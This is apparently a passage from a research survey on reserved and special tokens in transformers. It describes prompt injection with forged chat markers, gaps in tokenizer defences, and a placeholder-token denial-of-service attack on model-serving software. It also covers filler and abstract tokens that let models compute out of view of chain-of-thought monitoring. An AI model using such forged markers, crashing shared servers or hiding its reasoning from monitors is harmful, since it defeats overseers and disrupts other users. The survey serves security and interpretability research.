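| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 | 1.4 |

None of the three base models clearly favoured the reserved markers, and instruction tuning moved all three towards them. The effect of the extra tokens did not change significantly, so the models did not just become more sensitive to unusual tokenization.

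This supports the view that models learn during instruction tuning to treat the reserved markers as authoritative, but the scores are a poor measure of how strong the effect is. In Seed-OSS-36B, the reserved IDs multiply the odds by only 1.4, yet the identity gap is 59 points when the model writes a full response. Much of the effect must come before the model reaches the tool's name.

The same problem explains why Deng and colleagues found no effect in Qwen3-8B in an earlier 2026 study. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on text that looks like a tag.

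Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result. They again wrote the start of the tool call themselves, so the model only had to choose a tool, and the probability stayed above 99.8% on average. But when the model wrote its own response, the same split reduced the attack success rate by 54 points. The measurement skips the stage at which the model reasons and decides whether to call a tool, and the probability starts so close to 100% that the measurement can hardly detect a change. In Llama 3.1, where the probability starts lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

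### When the reserved ID adds little

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison and reached a more qualified conclusion. They gave five models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, and hid in the text an instruction to reply with a fixed string instead. When the system message only described the task, the injection succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with markers encoded as ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with markers encoded as reserved IDs. The appearance of a turn boundary thus raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and the reserved IDs added only 7.1 more.

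The reserved IDs had little room to add more, because the text alone had already brought the success rate to 92.8%. But with a different injected instruction, the rate was 92.0% with ordinary tokens and 90.8% with reserved IDs, so the IDs did not help despite some room for improvement.

The results changed when Yang and colleagues warned the model, in the system message, to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

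| Model | No markers | Marker text as ordinary tokens | Reserved IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The warning stopped almost every plain injection in Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, but forged markers with reserved IDs bypassed it nearly every time. Gemma 4 resisted both kinds of attack, and gpt-oss-20b followed the injected instruction however it was encoded. Reserved IDs therefore matter most in models that would otherwise resist an injection but still treat forged markers as real. A developer who tests only a prompt without the warning could easily conclude that the IDs are harmless.

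Forged tool results also succeeded more often with reserved IDs. In the two models whose templates have a tool role, when the system message only described the task, they succeeded in 33.1% of cases with reserved IDs and 7.4% without. Nearly all of the difference came from Qwen3.8 27B, where the rates were 66.2% with reserved IDs and 14.5% without.

However, removing the IDs can also make attacks more successful. When the injected text imitated a system message, the average success rate rose from 46.9% with reserved IDs to 68.0% without them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Zhan and colleagues also forged a system message in that model, but their attack succeeded more often with the reserved IDs. They put their injections in tool results rather than user messages and asked for a tool call rather than a fixed reply. Neither experiment shows which of these differences is responsible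 for the opposite results.

### The standard option and the markers it misses

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option, split_special_tokens, that converts the text of special tokens into ordinary tokens. It is off by default. If developers turn it on for untrusted text, forged markers reach the model as ordinary tokens, as in the Split prompts.

The option does not cover every reserved token, because Hugging Face uses "special" in a narrower sense than usual. A developer can add a token to the vocabulary with or without labelling it special. The tokenizer recognises the written form of both kinds, but the option splits only the labelled ones. In many models, the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning are not labelled special. One likely reason is that software often drops labelled tokens when it converts a model's output to text, and an agent needs the tool markers in that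 text to know which tool to run.

Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which together use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves intact at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could forge. Qwen3 has six such markers and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have none.

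Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers. It affected 85% of those from Qwen and none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. They chose their models differently and counted only markers that the template produced in test conversations, so the two totals need not match.

The markers that the option doesn't cover also carry authority. When Zhan and colleagues forged only tool markers, the identity gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points in the four models they tested. This attack was weaker overall than a forged system message. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it succeeded 25 percentage points less often. The option therefore protects against the stronger attack but leaves the weaker one open in the part of the prompt where agents read text from strangers.

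Few developers seem to use the option. *Token Injection*, a 2025 conference talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues, put the share of open models that enable it at about 0% and reported that serving software would not start with it switched on. Applying it to a whole prompt is also a problem, because it would split the template's real markers along with the forged ones.

Both research teams therefore encode untrusted text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that can't recognise written markers, including tool markers, and keep the real markers as token IDs. Zhan and colleagues found that their version changed no tokens in 545 AgentDojo tool results without injections. Attackers who adapt to such a defence can still regain much of their earlier success. The defence also doesn't stop injections in plain language, which other developers try to counter with tokens trained as defences.

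### Crashes caused by placeholder tokens

Reserved IDs can also cause trouble before the model computes anything, because the serving software acts on some of them itself. Models that accept images or video use placeholder tokens to reserve positions in the prompt, and the serving software fills those positions with data from the uploaded file. If a user types the placeholder's written form, the tokenizer may produce the real token without a corresponding file.

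Ding and colleagues showed at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference that putting image or video placeholders in a text-only message could crash the software running the model. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, counted the placeholders and looked up the dimensions of an image or video for each. When the message contained only text, the lookup failed and the error stopped the whole engine. Since one server often handles requests from many people, a single message could interrupt the service for all of them. Ollama, a program for running models locally, crashed because it tried to read memory outside the permitted range.

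The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) lists six affected serving programs: vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, MLX, Ollama and Hugging Face TGI. It also names six platforms, including Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and NVIDIA NIM. Ding and colleagues reported the faults in July and August 2025 and presented the responses in their talk.

| Software or company | Status at the time of the talk |
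|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
| SGLang | No response |
| TensorRT-LLM | No response |
| Hugging Face TGI | No response |
| Ollama | No response |
| MLX | Developers did not consider it a vulnerability |
| Google | Fixed |
| NVIDIA | Fixed |
| Microsoft | Fixed |
| Meta | Classed as users disrupting only their own service |

The official record for vLLM dates the fix later than the talk, which had described the problem as already fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a May 2026 entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected. Operators who serve image or video models with vLLM therefore need version 0.20.0 or later. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* credits the discovery to Ding and Xu, and warns that in some deployments the server stays at reduced capacity until someone restarts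 it by hand.

OSV rates the fault as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates it as high. The ratings probably differ because OSV's score assumes that the attacker already has basic access rights to the system, although OSV's own description says that the attack needs no authentication. Without that assumption, the standard formula gives 7.5, which counts as high. The higher score is more appropriate for a public service that anyone can send messages to.

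Ding and colleagues also tried to use reserved tokens to read or alter other users' conversations. Their automated search found no way to do this, but it tested the systems without examining their code.

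## Pause and filler tokens and the computation behind them

Chat markers work because the model has learned what they mean, but pause and filler tokens have no meaning. Even so, some models answer more questions correctly when a row of dots separates the question from the answer, probably because they do extra computation at the dots' positions. This matters for safety because people check a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a row of dots contains no readable reasoning.

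### Width without depth

A transformer computes a vector for every position at every layer. The vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ depends on the vectors of that position and all earlier ones in the layer below:

$$z_t^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\big(z_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,z_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Adding $M$ filler tokens to the input of a model with $L$ layers produces $LM$ more vectors, which later positions can access through attention. If the fillers are all dots, they start from the same input vector, but each has a different position and preceding context, so their vectors can come to hold different information. Register tokens also add positions, mainly for storage.

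Fillers do not make the computation deeper. Any path from the question to the answer passes through at most $L$ layers, however many dots lie in between. Written reasoning adds depth because the model chooses each token with its last layer and then reads it with its first. In a model with 60 layers, 100 dots add 6,000 vectors, but the longest sequence of steps is still 60 layers. With 100 tokens of written reasoning, that sequence can reach about 6,000 layers. However, the model can process all the dots at once, whereas it has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

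### What padding adds in theory

Theorists describe this kind of wide, shallow computation with circuits of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether more than a set number of their inputs are on. These gates help with counting, so TC⁰ circuits can compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones), which AC⁰ circuits cannot.

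London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits. With polynomially many pause tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. The proof assigns a pause token to every gate and wire of an AC⁰ circuit. Two transformer layers then simulate one layer of gates. The first copies the gates' values to the wires, and the second combines them at the next gates.

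Without pause tokens, the same transformers can solve only some of the problems in AC⁰, because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate them and some AC⁰ problems need larger circuits. This argument allows the weights to be chosen freely for each input length. If a simple algorithm has to generate the weights, London and Kanade could prove that pauses add power only for transformers with a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pauses.

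When precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, padded transformers match TC⁰ in expressive power. London and Kanade could not prove that the pauses are necessary in this case, because too little is known about what TC⁰ circuits of limited size cannot compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also arrived at TC⁰, for a slightly different idealised transformer with one set of weights for all input lengths. Their construction gives every combination of $k$ input positions its own padding token, which takes $n^k$ tokens for an input of length $n$. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero, it would use a million tokens to test the combinations in parallel, one per token, and a later step would combine the results.

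Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough padding, these results depend on numerical precision and depth but hardly at all on the type of attention or the width of the vectors. Repeating a block of layers more often for longer inputs takes a padded transformer beyond TC⁰. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding and repetition as complementary, since padding adds workspace and repetition adds sequential depth. Written reasoning of polynomial length goes further, allowing a transformer to solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that some of those problems lie outside TC⁰, in which case no amount of padding alone could replace written reasoning for them.

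The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, none did better than chance at any length. When hints were added to the training, the models with pause tokens learned to output, at each pause, whether the input contained at least a given number of ones. Models without pauses learned the parity of the bits read so far, and their accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits. The models with pauses did far better. Some of that advantage may come from the different hints, but the pause models also beat a third group that had the same hints as they did, no pauses, and attention in both directions. That group was nearly perfect up to 200 bits.

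### From trained pauses to untrained dots

The first large experiments trained models to use pauses. For *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues inserted a pause token at random places in the pretraining text. They ignored the model's predictions wherever the next token was a pause, so the model learned to process pauses but not to produce them. During fine-tuning, they put a row of pauses after each question and took the model's answer only after the last one. Their 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD (questions about a given passage), 8 on CommonsenseQA and 1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gains were consistent only when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses.

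In tests from 2023, models without such training did not benefit from filler tokens. Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a deployed model's written reasoning with dots and saw no improvement over answering directly. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post about work at Redwood Research, reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, found that whether filler dots help a model depends on its training. Small transformers learned to solve artificial problems using dots only if their training also included written reasoning whose steps could run in parallel. When the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, dots did not help on inputs of length 12 or 14. One model trained this way scored above 95% at length 10, but it still reached 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

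Stronger models can use filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer maths problems immediately, with or without a line of filler counting from 1 to 100 or 300. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Competition maths, no filler | Competition maths, filler | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler |
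|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 31.8 |

A commenter suggested that filler might help only by signaling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by promising filler in the prompt and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as without any filler. Describing the numbers as "distractor tokens" in the prompt did not reduce the benefit. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as counting. The benefit therefore seems to come from the extra token positions themselves.

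Greenblatt's second post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), used questions that chain several facts. One asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The model has to get from 37 to Nebraska to the goldenrod without writing out the steps. Filler tokens counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on three-step questions and from 46% to 60% on two-step ones. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones.

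Extra width helps with a chain of steps, possibly because the model looks up several candidates for a later step in parallel and picks one once the earlier result is ready. The number of layers still limits how many steps the model can chain, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. This could lower the scores and might explain why filler apparently hurt Gemini's arithmetic. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface reporting it, which would make the scores too high.

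Results on smaller open models are less consistent. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested six kinds of filler on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 percentage points, whereas in Greenblatt's tests the weakest models gained nothing. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of filler and length, so it overstates the effect. The multiple-choice scores also depended only on which answer letter had the highest probability, so filler could change them by shifting the model's preference between letters. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing would give. In most models, more than 64 copies of the reserved padding token hurt performance, perhaps because the token had rarely appeared in such long runs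 during training.

### Decoding what happens at the dots

If a model computes something at the filler dots, its internal vectors should contain traces of that computation. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for these traces in two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). They used four kinds of question whose intermediate results are easy to name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

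| Task | Example | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | Values defined one after another in the question | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

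Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but on the one-fact task, scrambled numbers or letters led to scores roughly 10 points lower. Filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the idea that filler provides a workspace, because a position in these models can only attend to the text before it, so filler that precedes the question cannot be used to work on it. The effect is not universal even among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

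Attention patterns show how information gets from the question to the answer. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention in DeepSeek-V3 went directly to the question. Adding filler reduced this to 3–4% at the same layer, while the filler received 13% of the attention when there were 10 filler tokens and 18% when there were 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to each other.

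Attention to the filler positions does not prove that the model uses their contents, so Brauer and colleagues moved those contents from one question to another. They did this for 500 pairs of questions, each adding the same number to two different facts. The transplant raised the donor question's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. For sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. The model therefore stores particular values at particular filler positions and uses them.

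The team read the values with a method called the logit lens, which compares a vector from an earlier layer with every token's output vector, as the model normally does with its final vector. If the token "74" scores highly at a dot, the vector there probably represents the atomic number of tungsten. In sums of two facts, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, which means the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

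Someone auditing a model would not know in advance which values to look for, so the team built a procedure that needs no labels or training. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers and subtracts each token's average probability across all questions, which removes tokens that score highly everywhere. It then sums the remaining scores and lists the top 50 tokens. A second language model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, uses the list to guess what the first model was working on.

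The next table shows how often the correct intermediate values appeared among the top two tokens on the list, or among the top two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums, both numbers had to appear.

| Task and model | List alone | With judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek-V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek-V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter, DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
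| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered about a quarter of the questions on sums of two facts.

The judge's contribution is also open to doubt, because some of its success may come from traces of the question rather than from the model's calculation. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in the lists with random ones, the judge still named both in 39.2% of DeepSeek-V3's cases and 28.2% of Kimi K2's. It had presumably worked them out from words such as the names of elements, which also occur in the question. The equations are better evidence, because their invented variable names offer no such clues and the middle value can be recovered from the list alone 82% of the time.

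The model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, did so in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8%.

### Reasoning in a reserved vocabulary

Dots cannot carry a result from one step to the next because they are all the same, but a model that can choose between different meaningless tokens does not have this limit. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a vocabulary of 64 new reserved tokens, a method they called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens between two markers, then answers in ordinary language.

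The new tokens start with random vectors, so the model first has to learn to use them. The warm-up has two phases, which Ramji and colleagues repeated three times:

1. The model trains on a sequence made up of a question, written reasoning, abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can read the reasoning but the answer cannot, so anything useful in the reasoning has to pass through the abstract tokens. In the first round these are random, and in later rounds the model chooses them.
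2. The researchers remove the written reasoning. The model produces abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on these together with the correct answer.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model generates several abstract sequences and answers for each question, gpt-oss-20b scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The table compares this with written reasoning in Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in both cases. The token counts include the answer.

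| Test | Written: score | Written: tokens | Abstract: score | Abstract: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

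On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and scored less than two points lower. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.4, and fine-tuning it on answers without reasoning raised that to 85.8. The abstract tokens and the reinforcement learning together therefore account for about five points.

On AIME, the hardest test, the model evidently still did much of its work in words. It could write at most 128 abstract tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens were ordinary text in the answer.

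The order of the abstract tokens matters. Shuffling them lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6 to 82.8, whereas shuffling identical dots would change nothing. Cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens lowered the score to 84.6. A choice among 64 tokens can carry six bits, and the model processes each chosen token starting from its first layer. The abstract tokens therefore add sequential depth, as written reasoning does, so the theoretical limits on padding do not apply to them.

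Ramji and colleagues also tested plain pause tokens, added only during fine-tuning. The tokens lowered the score in every setting tested, for example from 82.4 to 78.6 on MATH-500. This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' finding that pauses need to be part of pretraining.

### Pauses the model asks for

That finding may depend on how the developer inserts the pauses. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) placed up to three pauses after every token and gave each successive pause its own identity. With this arrangement, pauses helped even when they were first introduced in fine-tuning.

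They also let the model decide how many pauses to use. They took spare tokens from the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models and turned one into a "don't know" output. At each step $i$, the model gives this output a probability $d_i$ and otherwise predicts the next token, with probability $t_i$ of being right. The chance that it answers at step $i$, and the training loss over $M$ steps, are

$$q_i = (1-d_i)\prod_{j<i} d_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,t_i$$

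with $d_M=0$, so that the last step always produces an answer. The loss is low when the model waits where waiting helps and answers where it is ready.

In Gemma 3 4B, three fixed pauses lowered perplexity from 10.67 to 10.36, and three self-paced ones lowered it to 10.13. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.6% to 53.2% with fixed pauses and 53.9% with self-paced ones, so fixed pauses alone gave most of the gain. The model used few pauses after fragments such as "didn", where the continuation is obvious, and more after plural nouns such as "students". Self-pacing does not save computation, because the software inserts all three pauses every time and the model only selects which output to use.

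### What readers of a model's reasoning can still check

A reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether a model is computing something at the dots. Banning dots would not solve this, since meaningless Latin and repeated questions worked just as well in Greenblatt's tests. A model could probably do the same while writing ordinary sentences about something else.

So far, models do little hidden computation compared with what they do in writing. On the competition problems where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, written reasoning raised it to 90.6%. So for now, someone who reads the reasoning on a hard problem probably sees most of the work the answer needed. A short hidden computation could still matter if it determines what the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

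London and Kanade argued in 2025 that pause tokens pose only a limited risk of deceptive reasoning, and gave two reasons. The first was that models learn from step-by-step text and so would not naturally learn to use fillers. Later results contradict this, since Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all benefit from fillers without special training. The second was that padding adds no computational depth, which is still true of dots.

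It does not hold for a reserved vocabulary. Abstract tokens give a model sequential steps that no one can read, with almost no loss of accuracy on most of the tests. They also make answers much cheaper to generate, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that auditors could study the abstract tokens directly, but their analysis covers only how often the tokens occur and what happens when they are shuffled or cut short. The decoding method for dots might also work on abstract tokens, since it reads the model's internal vectors rather than the tokens.

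Even for dots, decoding has worked only on tasks whose intermediate results correspond to a number or a name, and only in models that were not trained to hide those results. A goal or an intention may not correspond to any token. The logit lens also misses information that does not align with the output vectors, and a model under pressure to evade monitoring might learn to store information that way.

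The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to the closed models in which Greenblatt found some of the largest gains. Only those models' developers can check whether the hidden steps remain readable as models become more capable. Researchers could already run a harder test on open models by training one to solve the same problems with fillers, penalising it whenever the decoder succeeds, and checking whether it remains accurate.

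## Register tokens and positions a model uses as storage

Some models use parts of their ordinary input as extra workspace, even without filler tokens and without being designed to do so. Researchers first documented this clearly in image models and proposed register tokens as a remedy.

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each, much as a language model does for each token. Most versions add a class token, an extra position whose final vector summarises the whole image. Unlike in a language model, every position can attend to every other, including later ones.

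### Background patches that describe the whole image

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, a strong image model, worked badly with a method that locates objects from a model's attention features. They found that a few image patches had abnormally long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a length between 0 and 100 at the output, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They mostly belonged to plain background patches that looked like their neighbours.

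To learn what the long vectors contained, the team trained linear classifiers on a single vector from each image. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| What the classifier had to identify | Class token | Normal patch | Patch with a long vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | not tested | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Object category (ImageNet) | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
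| Type of car | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The long vectors had lost much of the information about their own patches, but a classifier could identify the aircraft or car in the picture from just one of these vectors, taken from a background patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns which patches are redundant and reuses their positions to store and process information about the whole image.

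Their remedy was to add positions that correspond to no part of the image. Each of these registers starts from a learned vector, which is the same for every image, and passes through all the layers along with the patches. The software then discards the register's output. A 2020 language model for translation had already used similar memory tokens.

One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though the main experiments used four. A DINOv2 model retrained with registers improved from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet, and its object-location score on the VOC 2007 test set rose from 35.3 to 55.4. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, the long vectors also disappeared, but the object-location score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

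*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the work and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. It also found long vectors in several models with fewer than 300 million parameters, so size alone does not explain them. In a mid-sized DINOv2 model, some patches drew a lot of attention without having long vectors, which means the two symptoms can occur separately.

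The storage explanation did not hold for hierarchical vision transformers, which process an image at several resolutions. In one, PVT-b2, the patches with the longest vectors were less useful than normal patches for classifying the image, but their positions could be predicted from them with 100% accuracy. This score may just mean that the long vectors always occur in the same place. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause of the long vectors unknown.

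### Moving the activations without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained a similar effect by editing the computation of a finished model. They traced the long vectors in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward block (a neuron here is one of the block's internal values). Their method has three steps:

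1. Run the model on many images and find the neurons that are most active at the positions with long vectors.
2. Add an extra position to the input, with a vector of zeros.
3. During each run, copy each neuron's highest activation to the extra position and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

The long vector then forms at the extra position, and the patches return to normal. This raised DINOv2's object-location score on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. It had almost no effect on OpenCLIP's score.

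The experiment shows that these neurons control where the long vectors appear, and that the model needs those vectors at some position. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without providing another position for the vectors, the OpenCLIP model's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%.

### Attention sinks in language models

Language models have a close counterpart. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, and each head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ for every position. The head's output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values:

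$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights always sum to one, even when the earlier text contains nothing relevant to the head. Many heads then put most of their weight on an uninformative position, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. Researchers call this position an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found sinks in every major type of transformer, including on background patches in image models.

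An attention sink can effectively turn a head off when it isn't needed. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. The marker's value vector is very short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the computation.

Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need this switch because every attention layer mixes vectors from different positions, and too much mixing would make the vectors all alike. As evidence, they found more sinks in larger models. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads gave the first position at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 46% in the 8B version.

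Small models trained without a fixed start marker still formed a sink on whatever token came first. When a model was always trained with the marker, removing it raised the prediction error (the loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. The sink therefore depends mainly on position, but a model can become dependent on one particular token there.

### How very large activations arise

Sinks usually occur together with a few very large numbers in the same position's vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that one layer of Llama 2 7B had at most four of them among about 40,000 numbers. The largest was around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. They occurred only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and always in the same two entries of the vector.

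Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these numbers arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$. An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along that direction, and its output in an affected entry $k$ is approximately

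$$F_k(\tilde h)\approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised vector and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Later layers keep the result until a block near the end cancels it.

Normalisation then removes most of what distinguished the token. For example, a vector might have 4,096 entries, two of them 2,500 and 1,500 and the rest around 0.2. RMSNorm divides every entry by about 46, leaving roughly 55 and 33 in the two large entries and 0.004 in the others. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input for any token with the same two large entries, whatever word it stood for.

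In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced these large activations when placed first. The exceptions were mainly under-trained tokens, rare characters whose input vectors had stayed close to their starting values. Llama 3 8B had 300 of them. A text that begins with such a token may lack the usual sink, but this should seldom matter because a start-of-text or chat marker normally comes first.

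Models can also form sinks without very large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of sinks. Giving each head a gate that could switch off its output directly removed almost all the sinks, with little effect on perplexity. This is good evidence that sinks mainly serve to switch heads off.

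### Stored content or a fixed constant

To test whether these positions store information about the input, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the very large activations at the layer where they first appear.

| Change to the large activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
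| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over many texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The models depend on these large activations, but their values do not need to vary with the text. They act as a constant that the model could not otherwise supply to its attention layers. A small GPT-2 model given an explicit learned constant for this purpose performed equally well and never developed them.

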